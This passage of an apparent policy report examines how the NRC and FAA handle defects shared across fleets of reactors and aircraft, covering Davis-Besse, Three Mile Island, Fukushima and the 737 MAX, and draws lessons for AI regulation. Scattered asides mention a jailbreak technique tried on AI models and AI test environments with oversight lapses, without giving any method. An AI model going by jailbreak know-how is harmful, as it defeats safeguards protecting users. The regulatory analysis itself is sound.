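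Other parts of the process may not last. In Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations wholesale within 18 months. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists several proposed changes to Part 50, which contains both 50.54(f) and the backfit rule. It also lists a rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who have been able to comment on bulletins and generic letters. As of mid-July 2026, the backfit rule still had the exceptions described here.

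### What the industry complained about

Reactor owners have long argued that the NRC gets around the backfit rule by asking for what it cannot easily require. In June 1998 the Senate Appropriations Committee took up the complaint, listing "generic communications that reactor operators feel obligated to follow" among the NRC's informal ways of imposing requirements. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, followed with a letter and two meetings. *Revisions to Generic Communication Program* (SECY-99-143; Travers, 1999) records the complaints and the NRC staff's replies.

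NEI thought the NRC cited 50.54(f) too often. A demand for sworn answers, with the words "suspended, or revoked" in the legal citation, created a sense of urgency that many of the issues didn't deserve. The staff gave way on this. They agreed to try other methods first, such as telephone surveys, inspectors already at the plants and discussions with industry groups, and to cite the regulation in generic letters only when those failed. They also pointed out that they had been citing it routinely in part because the industry had earlier criticized them for not naming the legal basis of their requests. (The concession did not turn generic letters into optional reading. The 2009 directive still provides for a required written response.)

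NEI also proposed firm limits on the NRC's power to demand sworn answers, and the staff refused. One proposal would have allowed demands only when a matter had already reached the threshold for a possible license action. This would have defeated the purpose, since the NRC often needs the answers to know whether a matter has reached that threshold. Another would have limited demands to information that licensees already had. Under such a limit, a regulator in June 2026 could have asked OpenAI and Google whether they had already tried Amazon's jailbreak technique on their own models, but could not have asked them to try it and report the results.

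NEI objected to the compliance exception because some of the underlying standards were "broad and fluid", so the staff could find noncompliance almost anywhere. The NRC's lawyers considered past uses of the exception defensible, and the staff kept it. But the staff agreed to prepare a simplified comparison of costs and benefits whenever they used it.

The staff's legal position was that a generic communication cannot be a backfit because it cannot impose a requirement. In practice they conceded much of the point, since their internal procedures already treated requested actions as potential backfits. They probably had little choice, because few executives would lightly refuse a request from the agency that can suspend their license. This pressure can be useful, because it gets repairs done in weeks when an order might delay them for months, but it also means that "voluntary" action needs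 some of the same checks as compulsory action.

According to Travers, utilities had been wary of voluntary programs in earlier years partly because they could usually pass the cost of formal regulatory action on to their customers, but not the cost of voluntary work. By 1999 they had come to see some advantages in such programs.

The NRC was less careful about following up on the answers it received. The 2005 audit found that the agency lacked adequate controls to ensure that licensees did what it asked in generic communications, and had no sound basis for concluding that the program was effective. The program took few resources, with the reactor office spending $43,000 and using the equivalent of about six full-time employees in fiscal 2004, not counting work by two other offices.

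### Five plants and one computer code

The NRC's most drastic response to a shared fault followed a discrepancy in design calculations, not an accident. On March 13, 1979, it ordered the owners of five reactors to shut them down within 48 hours: Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed piping for all five with the same computer code. During later work on Beaver Valley, engineers noticed that the old code and a newer one gave different figures for the stress an earthquake would put on the pipes.

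The old code contained an error in how it added forces. An earthquake shakes a pipe horizontally and vertically at once, and the code calculated the load from each direction separately. It then added the two with their plus and minus signs, so that a load in one direction could cancel a load in the other. Suppose the horizontal shaking produces a load of +40 units at some point in a pipe and the vertical shaking produces −30. The code would report a load of 10. But the peaks need not come at the same moment, and the signs can differ from one moment to the next, so an engineer can't count on the cancellation. A standard method is to take the square root of the sum of the squares:

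√(40² + 30²) = 50

The pipe would have to withstand five times the load that the code reported. If the pipe broke in an earthquake, the plant could lose cooling water when it needed it.

The scope of the orders was unusually easy to defend, because a record showed that the same faulty calculation had been used for the piping at each plant. This was true even though the plants had different owners and their reactors came from more than one manufacturer. The decision to shut the plants down is more debatable. A damaging earthquake was unlikely in any given month, and the NRC could have left the plants running while engineers repeated the calculations. But nobody knew which pipes were too weak, so there was no obvious interim repair.

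In April the NRC followed with Bulletin 79-07, asking reactor owners generally about the method of adding loads, regardless of which firm's software had used it. The NRC suspended the plants it knew had used the code and questioned the rest about the underlying mistake, which another programmer could have made independently.

A supplier that finds such an error today has its own duty to report it under 10 CFR Part 21, which requires companies that provide safety-related parts or services for nuclear plants to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. The supplier generally has 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect. Once a director or responsible officer learns that the defect is reportable, the company has two days to give initial notice and 30 days to send a written report, which must identify the facilities that have the part. If the supplier doesn't know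 enough about how its customers use the part to judge the danger, it must warn them within five working days of concluding this.

A duty like this would have made Irregular, the AI testing firm, name its other affected customers, though perhaps not quickly. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on July 27, so a 60-day evaluation period would have ended on September 25, seven weeks after Meta's case became public. An AI version of the rule would need a shorter evaluation period, or a duty to name customers before the evaluation ends.

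### Three Mile Island, vendor by vendor

Fifteen days after the piping orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it, but the operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

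Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had designed the reactor, and the NRC started with B&W's other customers. It sent them Bulletin 79-05 on April 1, four days after the accident began, and a longer version on April 5. By April 14 it had sent separate bulletins to the owners of reactors from Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and General Electric. The NRC adapted the bulletins to each vendor's design, but they shared core instructions, including when operators should leave automatic safety systems alone.

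The Westinghouse bulletin shows why it was worth questioning plants of other designs. Many Westinghouse plants started their emergency cooling automatically only when the pressure and the water level in the pressurizer were both low. At Three Mile Island, the pressure had fallen while the level was high, so the same leak at one of those Westinghouse plants might never have triggered the automatic system. The NRC asked the owners to change the setting so that low pressure alone would be enough. B&W plants, including Three Mile Island, already worked that way, so a review limited to them would have missed the weakness.

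The shutdowns covered a much narrower group of plants, those with B&W reactors. B&W's steam generators held relatively little water, so they boiled dry quickly when the supply stopped, leaving operators less time to react. Nine B&W reactors had operating licenses, two of them at Three Mile Island. The owners of the other seven agreed to shut them down or keep them shut, and the NRC confirmed the agreements with orders in May. Before restarting, the owners had to improve the backup water supply to the steam generators, make the reactor shut down automatically when the main supply failed, analyze small leaks more thoroughly and retrain their operators. Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants had no equivalent shutdown. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had been down for refueling, stayed shut until 1985.

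A letter to Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) customers might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, 18 months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a B&W plant in Ohio. The operators made the same mistake with the emergency cooling that operators later made at Three Mile Island, but the reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. B&W engineers urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The NRC also knew about the event and did not alert the other owners to the operators' error.

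That error was more one of judgment than of equipment. Lochbaum complains that very few generic communications deal with human performance, and that the overwhelming majority concern defective, badly installed or badly maintained components. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a flagged evaluation continue. A program with the same bias would have notified other developers about the flawed software tool, but perhaps not about the staff's decision.

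### The orders after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The NRC escalated its response almost one step at a time. It issued an information notice within a week. In May it sent Bulletin 2011-01, which required reactor owners to give sworn answers about their equipment and plans for keeping fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. On March 12, 2012, it issued three orders and a 50.54(f) letter.

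Two of the orders went to all operating power reactors. One required owners to be able to keep the fuel cool after a natural disaster knocked out the plant's normal power and cooling, which they have done largely with portable pumps and generators. The other required reliable instruments to measure the water level in the pools where plants store used fuel. Any reactor's fuel melts if it goes without cooling for long enough, whatever the cause, so the NRC could issue the first order without showing that each plant could be hit by a tsunami.

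Earthquake and flood risks differ from site to site, so the NRC used the 50.54(f) letter to request information from plant owners. It told them to recalculate those risks with up-to-date methods, inspect their existing defenses, and report back. The NRC could then decide which plants needed stronger walls or supports.

The third order went only to the 31 reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments, two General Electric designs. The containment is the structure around the reactor meant to hold in radioactive material. These two designs are relatively small, so pressure builds up faster during an accident. The reactors that melted at Fukushima had Mark I containments, and their operators had struggled to vent the steam. The order required reliable vents, with pipes strong enough to carry the steam outside without bursting. The NRC included Mark II, which had not failed in the same way at Fukushima,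 because it was also small and had a similar weakness.

In a 1989 generic letter, the NRC had already urged owners of Mark I plants, but not Mark II plants, to install such vents. Many owners complied, but the NRC did not review most of the designs in detail, and by 2012 the vents' reliability varied widely. This is a better argument for orders than anything in the 1999 debate, because it shows that nearly every owner may act on a request and the regulator may still not know whether the changes work. Even the 2012 order proved too weak, and the NRC replaced it in 2013 with one that required the vents to work after the fuel had begun to melt.

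The backfit rule did not stop any of the 2012 orders. The Commission treated the portable equipment and the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that they were worth the cost. For the pool instruments, it instead exempted the order from the rule. Because the Commission can exempt its own orders, the rule's cost test is weaker than its text suggests, although the Commission used the exemption here for fairly inexpensive equipment after a very large accident.

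The rule had more effect later, when the NRC wrote permanent regulations for such disasters. Its draft included new requirements for estimating radiation doses from several damaged sources at once. According to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*, a commenter objected that the agency had not shown these were necessary for adequate protection, since a plant that complies with existing rules and orders is presumed to be safe enough already. The NRC removed the requirements.

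The 2012 orders gave owners until the end of 2016 at the latest to finish the work, almost six years after the accident. That was tolerable for reactors, which run for decades with much the same equipment. AI models can change within months, as when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September.

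## How well did ranking reactors by susceptibility work at Davis-Besse?

In 2001 the NRC questioned the owners of all the country's pressurized-water reactors about a fault found at one plant. It also ranked the reactors by how likely they were to have the same fault, and asked the owners of those most at risk to inspect first. Davis-Besse, in Ohio, was in the high-risk class, but its owner got the inspection delayed. When workers inspected the reactor, they found much worse damage than anyone had been looking for.

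### Cracks at Oconee

A pressurized-water reactor sits in a steel vessel with a removable lid, called the vessel head. The head at Davis-Besse was 18 feet across and 6 inches thick, and it weighed 80 tons. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that slowly cracks under stress in hot water. Plants had reported such cracks since the 1980s, and most ran lengthwise. A crack that runs around the nozzle is more dangerous. If it goes nearly all the way around, the pressure can blow the nozzle out, and the reactor then loses cooling water through the hole.

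In 1993 the NRC concluded that the cracking was not an immediate safety concern. It expected the cracks to run lengthwise and to leak enough that workers would notice in time. In February 2001, workers at Oconee 3 in South Carolina found less than a cubic inch of boric acid around 9 of the reactor's 69 nozzles. The cooling water contains boric acid, which forms crystals where the water leaks out. While repairing two of the nozzles, the workers discovered cracks that ran nearly halfway around them, about 165 degrees. An ultrasonic test had already detected the cracks, but the owner had misread the signals as harmless.

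The NRC described the cracks to other owners on April 30 in an information notice, *Through-Wall Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Control Rod Drive Mechanism* (2001). On August 3 it issued Bulletin 2001-01, *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), which required a sworn reply within 30 days.

### Ranking 69 reactors

An industry research program produced the ranking. It calculated how many more years at full power each plant's head would need to match Oconee 3's exposure to heat at the time of the discovery. A plant three years behind Oconee 3 was therefore more urgent than one 20 years behind. The NRC sorted the plants into four classes. The reactor counts below come from its instruction to inspectors, also titled *Circumferential Cracking of Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Penetration Nozzles* (2001), which lists 67 of the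 69 reactors then operating.

| Class | Years behind Oconee 3 | Reactors | Inspection the NRC suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Already cracked** | Not applicable | 5 | A test that can detect cracks inside the metal, on every nozzle |
| **High** | Less than 5 | 7 | A visual check of every nozzle, with proof that a crack would leave a visible deposit, or the test above |
| **Moderate** | 5 to 30 | 32 | A visual check of every nozzle that can detect small deposits |
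| **Low** | More than 30 | 23 | Nothing beyond existing requirements |

The NRC had limited trust in the ranking. The model was a starting point, but the bulletin describes it as having "large uncertainties and no predictive capability". One reason for doubt was that Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1 had cracked even though an earlier ranking put it more than 15 years behind the most vulnerable plant. Another was that some of the new cracks were in the welds, which were made of a different alloy from the nozzles, and the model considered only the nozzle metal.

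But the NRC was using the ranking to decide how thorough each plant's inspection should be, and every owner still had to answer the bulletin's questions about nozzles, insulation and inspections over the previous four years. If the model put a plant in the wrong class, the NRC at least had a description of that plant and could reclassify it.

A high ranking was also far from proof of a crack. An early count by Nuclear Engineering International covered 13 reactors that had cracks or were highly susceptible to them. Four had needed repairs, seven had shown no cracks and two had yet to inspect. (The count apparently covers only the latest inspections, since five reactors had known cracks before the bulletin.)

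For reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer was a better guide to cracking than the susceptibility calculation. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that all six of the company's other operating reactors had cracked nozzles by the time the NRC had to decide about Davis-Besse. One of them, Crystal River 3 in Florida, had ranked only as moderately susceptible. How the company designed or built its reactors may have contributed to the cracking, and a model based on time and temperature would have missed that.

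### Almost seven more weeks

The bulletin asked owners in the top two classes to inspect by December 31, 2001, or explain why they could safely wait. The date was not a regulatory requirement, as Brian Sheron of the NRC insisted in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). By late fall only Davis-Besse and Cook 2, in Michigan, had not inspected. Cook 2 proposed mid-January, and the NRC agreed, giving the plant credit for having been shut down for about a month that fall.

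FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown planned for the end of March. In September the NRC's staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles the agency applies to license changes, and they later doubted that it met even that one. In November they sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant down.

A nozzle leak would have violated the plant's license and given the NRC a straightforward reason to close it. Every sister reactor had leaked, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had too. But NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak at Davis-Besse, which they could get only by shutting the plant down to look. GAO called this a Catch-22. The staff instead based the draft order on a potentially hazardous condition.

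At the end of November, the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut down by February 16, to assign a specific operator to start emergency cooling in an accident, and to lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F. The NRC accepted within days. The lower temperature would slow the cracking by about a quarter, according to the formula the NRC adopted later. Over two months, that would avoid roughly two weeks of aging, very little for a plant that had been running since the 1970s.

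### The hole in the vessel head

After the February shutdown, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the head and found three cracked nozzles, about what the NRC's staff had predicted. They also found that acid from a leak had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity through the steel beside one nozzle. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there. It was not designed to hold pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup safety systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

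The ranking had correctly identified Davis-Besse as a plant to inspect, but it estimated only when nozzles would crack. The damage a leak then did to the head depended on how long wet boric acid stayed on the steel, and so partly on whether the owner kept the head clean. Two plants with identical temperature histories would have the same rank even if one owner cleaned the head at every refueling and the other left the deposits for years.

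There was plenty of evidence of a leak at Davis-Besse. Before mid-1998 the reactor lost at most about 0.06 gallons of water per minute from unidentified sources. After a repair in 1999 it was still losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons per minute, but the NRC allowed up to one gallon, so its inspectors did not press the matter. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak beside the cavity at 0.025 gallons per minute, a fortieth of the limit. Between late 1998 and May 2001, the company had to clean boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times, though they had seldom needed it before. Rust particles also collected in the air monitors' filters. Nuclear Engineering International reports that FirstEnergy later acknowledged its staff had recognized each of these problems but "no collective significance was recognised".

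The other failure was FirstEnergy's incomplete answer to the bulletin, which asked owners to describe their recent inspections and anything that kept them from seeing the bare metal of the head. FirstEnergy did not report that old boric acid covered part of the head. Its work orders and later reports indicated that it had cleaned the head during the 2000 refueling, but GAO found that it had not. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of the rust-colored deposits that year. The inspector did not recall them, but said he would not have thought the condition significant at the time.

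In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Requiring answers under oath helped prosecutors later but did not get the NRC accurate answers in 2001. Photographs or video of the reactor head might have given the NRC accurate information. An AI regulator could ask for the records of a test as well as the developer's account of it, since a developer can overlook evidence in its own files, as Anthropic did.

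### What the investigators concluded

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general found that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay, and that the NRC appeared to have informally adopted an unreasonable standard of "absolute proof" for closing a plant. The head of the NRC's reactor office told investigators that he had lacked a regulatory basis for the draft order and so had never intended to issue it, although the agency's lawyers and other responsible staff had approved it. The inspector general also found that the December 31 deadline had no scientific basis. The staff struggled to explain why it was safer than January 1, and had picked it to give owners five months to make arrangements.

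The commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the nozzles posed no significant safety concern through February 16. The inspection had confirmed the staff's estimate of the cracking. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, and he considered it unfair to judge the decision by what they learned later. He conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's precautions.

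The staff were deciding whether to postpone an inspection, and one reason to inspect is that something unexpected may be wrong. Meserve is right that they could not have weighed a danger they didn't know about. But their risk estimate concerned cracked nozzles, so even if it was accurate, it was weak evidence that the head was safe. In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the head could have lasted 2 to 13 months after the shutdown. If the low end is right, running until March 31, as FirstEnergy originally planned, would have used up most of that time.

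GAO concluded in May 2004 that the decision process lacked credibility. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so it used its guidance on license amendments, which did not say what should happen if a plant failed some of its principles. The NRC took a year to explain its decision to FirstEnergy in writing. The risk estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepts, and GAO's consultants found that it understated the danger. The decision was too poorly documented for GAO to judge whether it was reasonable. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, and the NRC replied that its existing guidance was sufficient.

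The inspector general also examined the NRC's oversight of the 2000 refueling. The agency was more contrite about this. In a January 2004 memorandum, one of its senior managers acknowledged an "institutional failure", according to Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*.

### The formula in the 2003 order

Eleven days after the discovery of the cavity, the NRC sent Bulletin 2002-01 to the owners of all pressurized-water reactors, asking about the condition of their vessel heads and their programs for controlling boric acid. None reported similar damage. A third bulletin in August asked for inspection plans, and many owners replied that they would follow guidance the industry was still writing. In February 2003 the NRC imposed its own rules in Order EA-03-009, *All Pressurized Water Reactor Licensees; Order Modifying Licenses (Effective Immediately)*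 (2003).

The order required every owner to calculate the head's "effective degradation years" (EDY). For a head that has always run at one temperature, the formula is:

EDY = operating years × exp[−(Q/R) × (1/T − 1/Tref)]

T is the temperature of the head at full power, and Tref is a reference temperature of 600°F. Both must be in degrees Rankine (Fahrenheit plus 459.67). Q, the activation energy, determines how steeply cracking speeds up with heat, and the order sets it at 50 kilocalories per mole. R is the gas constant, 0.001103 kilocalories per mole per degree Rankine. A year at 600°F counts as one degradation year. If the temperature has changed over the plant's life, the owner calculates each period separately and adds the results.

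Take a head that has run for 15 years at 605°F, Davis-Besse's temperature before the compromise:

- Q/R = 50 / 0.001103 ≈ 45,331
- 1/1064.67 − 1/1059.67 ≈ −0.00000443
- EDY ≈ 15 × exp(0.201) ≈ 15 × 1.22 ≈ 18.3

For a head that has run for 15 years at 560°F, the exponent is about −1.68, so each year counts as 0.187 years and the total is about 2.8 years.

The order classes a plant as High above 12 EDY, Moderate from 8 to 12, and Low below 8. The hotter plant is High, so its owner must examine the bare metal of the whole head and test every nozzle at each refueling. The cooler plant is Low and can generally go three refuelings or five years, whichever is shorter, between visual examinations. It would need about 43 years of operation to reach 8 EDY, longer than its original 40-year license.

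A difference of 45 degrees can matter this much because the cracking is a known physical process that depends on heat in much the same way no matter who owns the plant. An AI regulator could easily copy the three classes, but it has no measured constant like Q for estimating how much more likely a jailbreak is to work on one developer's model than on another's.

The order also covered cases that the formula could miss. Any head that had already cracked in this way went into the High class regardless of its score, which would have moved Crystal River 3 up from Moderate. If workers found boron deposits on the head from any source, the owner had to inspect the affected area before restarting. This applied even to Low plants, because leaks from equipment above the head can corrode it even if every nozzle is sound.

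Owners could ask for exceptions, and the NRC granted many. In February 2004, the NRC revised the order to include the common exceptions and add a class for plants that had replaced their reactor vessel heads (NRC, 2004). The order was supposed to be temporary, but a permanent regulation did not take effect until October 2008, more than seven years after the cracks at Oconee (NRC, 2008).

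## How does the FAA decide that one aircraft's defect affects a fleet?

The NRC had to work out which reactors were enough like Oconee 3 to have the same cracks. The FAA usually has a better idea of which aircraft are alike, because it has approved their design. An airliner's type design is the set of drawings, specifications and other data to which the manufacturer must build every aircraft of that type. If a bracket breaks on one aircraft because the design made it too thin, it is too thin on all of them. (AI models have no approved design of this kind.)

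### The two-part test

The FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule that can require owners to inspect, repair or stop flying every aircraft of an affected design. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that is "likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design". A product can be an aircraft, an engine, a propeller or an appliance (a piece of equipment installed on an aircraft).

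If a mechanic cracks an engine mount with a forklift, the other aircraft are presumably fine, and the FAA would deal with the damaged one without a directive. If ordinary flying cracks the mount, every aircraft of that type will go through the same wear. The FAA can then issue a directive even though most of the mounts are still sound, because the condition is likely to "develop" in them. The NRC, by contrast, wanted proof of a leak at Davis-Besse itself.

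A directive applies to the aircraft, regardless of what its owner has or hasn't done. The FAA can ground the planes of an airline with a perfect record without accusing it of anything. Each flight in breach of a directive is a separate violation. An owner who has already altered the affected part must either comply or persuade the FAA that the alteration solved the problem.

Under a draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, staff may not drop a directive on the basis of the manufacturer's assurance that every aircraft already complies. Without the directive, the unsafe design would still be approved, and nothing would stop an owner from undoing the repair. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to an AI developer that says it has patched its model, since its next update could remove the patch.

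### Ordinary, immediate and emergency directives

The FAA has three ways to issue a directive, depending on how long it can wait.

| | When the FAA uses it | When the public can comment | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary directive** | There is time to consult | Before the rule is final | Everyone who operates an affected aircraft |
| **Immediately adopted directive** | The work is due before the FAA could finish consulting | Afterward | Everyone, once the published rule takes effect |
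| **Emergency directive** | The danger cannot wait even for publication | Afterward | Owners and operators who receive it, at once, and everyone else after publication |

In the ordinary procedure, the public normally has at least 30 days to comment on a proposal. The final rule can't go much beyond what the FAA proposed. For example, if the proposal covered a tail wheel, the FAA can't add the main landing gear to the final rule, even if a commenter suggests it. The FAA must find "good cause" to use the faster procedures, and in the manual it warns staff not to use them to make up for their own delays or heavy workload.

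The FAA has to publish an emergency directive within 30 days, in almost identical words, unless it replaces the directive immediately. If the two versions differed, two owners of the same aircraft could be under orders to fix the same danger in different ways. Publication also gives outsiders the FAA's reasons and a chance to dispute them. The Commerce Department's private letter to Anthropic gave competitors no such chance. (The FAA handles security-sensitive directives separately, so its procedures do allow for some secrecy.)

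The FAA often needs both an interim action, such as repeated inspections, and a terminating action, such as a redesigned part that ends the need for them. The manual requires a separate justification for each, because an emergency is not supposed to become an excuse for permanent requirements. If the inspections make the aircraft safe enough for now, the FAA can order them immediately but generally has to consult before requiring the new part. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to disconnect a test environment immediately, while taking comments on how all developers should build such environments in future.

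Anyone can propose a different deadline or an alternative method of compliance, meaning another way of dealing with the danger. The FAA must approve the proposal as providing an acceptable level of safety before anyone can use it. Owners can also often get permission to fly an aircraft to a repair shop, unless the FAA decides that even one flight is too dangerous.

### How the FAA estimates future accidents

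Part 39 does not define "unsafe" or "likely" in numbers. For large airliners, FAA engineers use a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. In simplified form, it comes down to a multiplication:

Expected fatal accidents = aircraft × remaining flights per aircraft × chance of the failure per flight × chance that the failure is fatal

Suppose 500 aircraft each have 20,000 flights left, or 10 million in total. If a valve fails once in a million flights, the fleet will have about ten failures. If one failure in 50 is fatal, the FAA should expect 0.2 fatal accidents, or roughly a one-in-five chance of a fatal accident if nobody fixes the valve.

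Engineers can count the aircraft and the flights, and they can estimate the failure rate from maintenance records if the records are reliable. The chance that a failure will be fatal is usually the hardest factor to estimate, because it often depends on what pilots will do in an emergency that few of them have seen. If half the valve failures were fatal instead of one in 50, the estimate would rise from 0.2 accidents to five.

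The total also depends on fleet size. Ten aircraft with a very dangerous valve could have a lower total than 5,000 aircraft with a fairly safe one, so the FAA also considers the risk on each flight.

### The 737 MAX after Lion Air

Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A bad reading from a single sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. By November 7, the FAA understood enough to send an emergency directive to US operators of the MAX. The directive gave them three days to add instructions to their flight manuals for recognizing the problem and cutting off the electric motor that was moving the tail surface. It required no change to the software, which Boeing was planning to revise.

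In late 2018, FAA engineers estimated that without a software fix, the MAX fleet, expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. A House committee released the analysis in December 2019, and its chairman, Peter DeFazio, accused the FAA of gambling with the public's safety.

The estimate of 15 crashes covered decades of flying. If 4,800 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Only about 300 MAXs were in service that winter, and together they accumulated about 110 aircraft-years in the four and a half months before the next crash. The estimate therefore implied roughly a 1% chance of a fatal accident in that time. That is a high risk for an airliner, but it makes grounding a much closer decision than the figure of 15 suggests.

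The estimate also depended heavily on the pilots, because the FAA reportedly assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly. On that assumption, a 1% chance of a crash means about one more malfunction over the same period, so the FAA was in effect expecting another emergency and counting on the crew to handle it. On March 10, 2019, the software misfired on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut off the motor, as instructed, but could not regain control, and all 157 people on board died. This was the one known case in which pilots faced the malfunction after the FAA had issued its instructions. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but it seems far more likely that its figure was wrong.

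China grounded its MAXs the next day, and Europe's regulator acted on March 12. The FAA said the same day that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13, when satellite data and wreckage suggested similarities between the two flights. The other regulators had acted without knowing the cause, but with good reason, since two crashes of a new model within five months, both shortly after takeoff, are unlikely to be a coincidence. The FAA had even more reason to act, because it already had an estimate that the same software would cause more crashes.

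The FAA's main mistake came earlier, in November 2018, when it chose too weak a remedy. It already knew how the software could crash an aircraft, and it had correctly decided that every MAX had the problem. The grounding it eventually ordered lasted until November 2020.

### The A320 and a flight computer

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where several passengers went to the hospital. Airbus traced the likely fault to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that tilt the aircraft up, down and sideways. The company concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in computers running a recent version of the software.

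On November 28, Airbus told airlines that around 6,000 A320-family aircraft needed a change before their next normal flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA followed with its own. EASA went first because it oversees the design of Airbus aircraft. Regulators generally rely on each other in this way. For example, according to SKYbrary's *Airworthiness Directive*, EASA automatically adopts a directive from the country responsible for an aircraft's design unless EASA issues a different one first.

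For most of the aircraft, the fix was to go back to the previous software version, which took a few hours. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By December 1, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

The order left out nearly half of the roughly 11,000 A320-family aircraft in service. Airlines record which computer and software version each aircraft has, so regulators could exclude aircraft without the suspect combination. If regulators had defined the class as "all A320s", they would have grounded thousands of aircraft unnecessarily.

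The cause was less certain than the list of affected aircraft. Some space weather specialists noted that solar radiation was unremarkable on October 30 and suggested a stray cosmic ray instead. This made little practical difference, because the older software had a long service record and was quick to install. If Airbus had the wrong explanation, airlines would have a busy weekend disrupted unnecessarily. A regulator can reasonably act on an unconfirmed explanation when the remedy is this easy and it knows exactly where to apply it.

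### The MD-11 and the DC-10

The FAA grounded the MD-11 in November 2025, although it had no remedy to offer. On November 4, the left engine of UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11, tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three crew members and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chair Homendy (2026) in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines.

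Four days later the FAA sent an emergency directive to every known US owner and operator of an MD-11. It prohibited 109 US-registered aircraft from flying until their owners had inspected them and made any necessary repairs by an FAA-approved method. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the published version, specifies no such method, so in practice the directive grounded the aircraft. It describes the cause of the engine's separation as "currently under investigation" but includes the FAA's formal finding that the same condition was likely to exist or develop in other aircraft.

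The FAA could not yet have known this for certain. The MD-11 belongs to the same family of aircraft as the DC-10, and in 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine in much the same way while taking off from Chicago. The government grounded the type, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the worldwide total at 274 aircraft. The NTSB then found that maintenance workers had damaged the aircraft by using a forklift to reattach the engine. If the UPS plane had been damaged in a similar way, a problem at one maintenance shop would have grounded every operator's MD-11s.

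But the 1979 case is a weak argument for waiting. Investigators found that a second airline had also used forklifts and damaged its own DC-10s, so the fault was shared even though it came from maintenance. In 2025 the FAA was also weighing the temporary loss of a small cargo fleet against the chance of another engine falling off over a city.

On November 14 the FAA replaced the directive with a broader one that added the DC-10 and the MD-10, a DC-10 with a modernized cockpit. Its one-sentence explanation was that the pylon, the structure joining the engine to the wing, was "similar in design" on all of them. The number of US-registered aircraft covered rose from 109 to 167. Few of the added aircraft were flying; ch-aviation counted seven active DC-10s and MD-10s in the United States, including four firefighting tankers, and eleven in storage.

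The legal test requires the same type design. Accepting a "similar" design was a fairly small departure from that test, because the FAA had approved the MD-11 as a later model on the DC-10's type certificate. European and American regulators made a comparable decision in 2026 after an Airbus EC 225 LP helicopter lost its horizontal stabilizer in flight. They included the older AS 332 because, according to the FAA, its design was similar and it "might also be affected". "Might" is weaker than "likely", and the directive was again interim.

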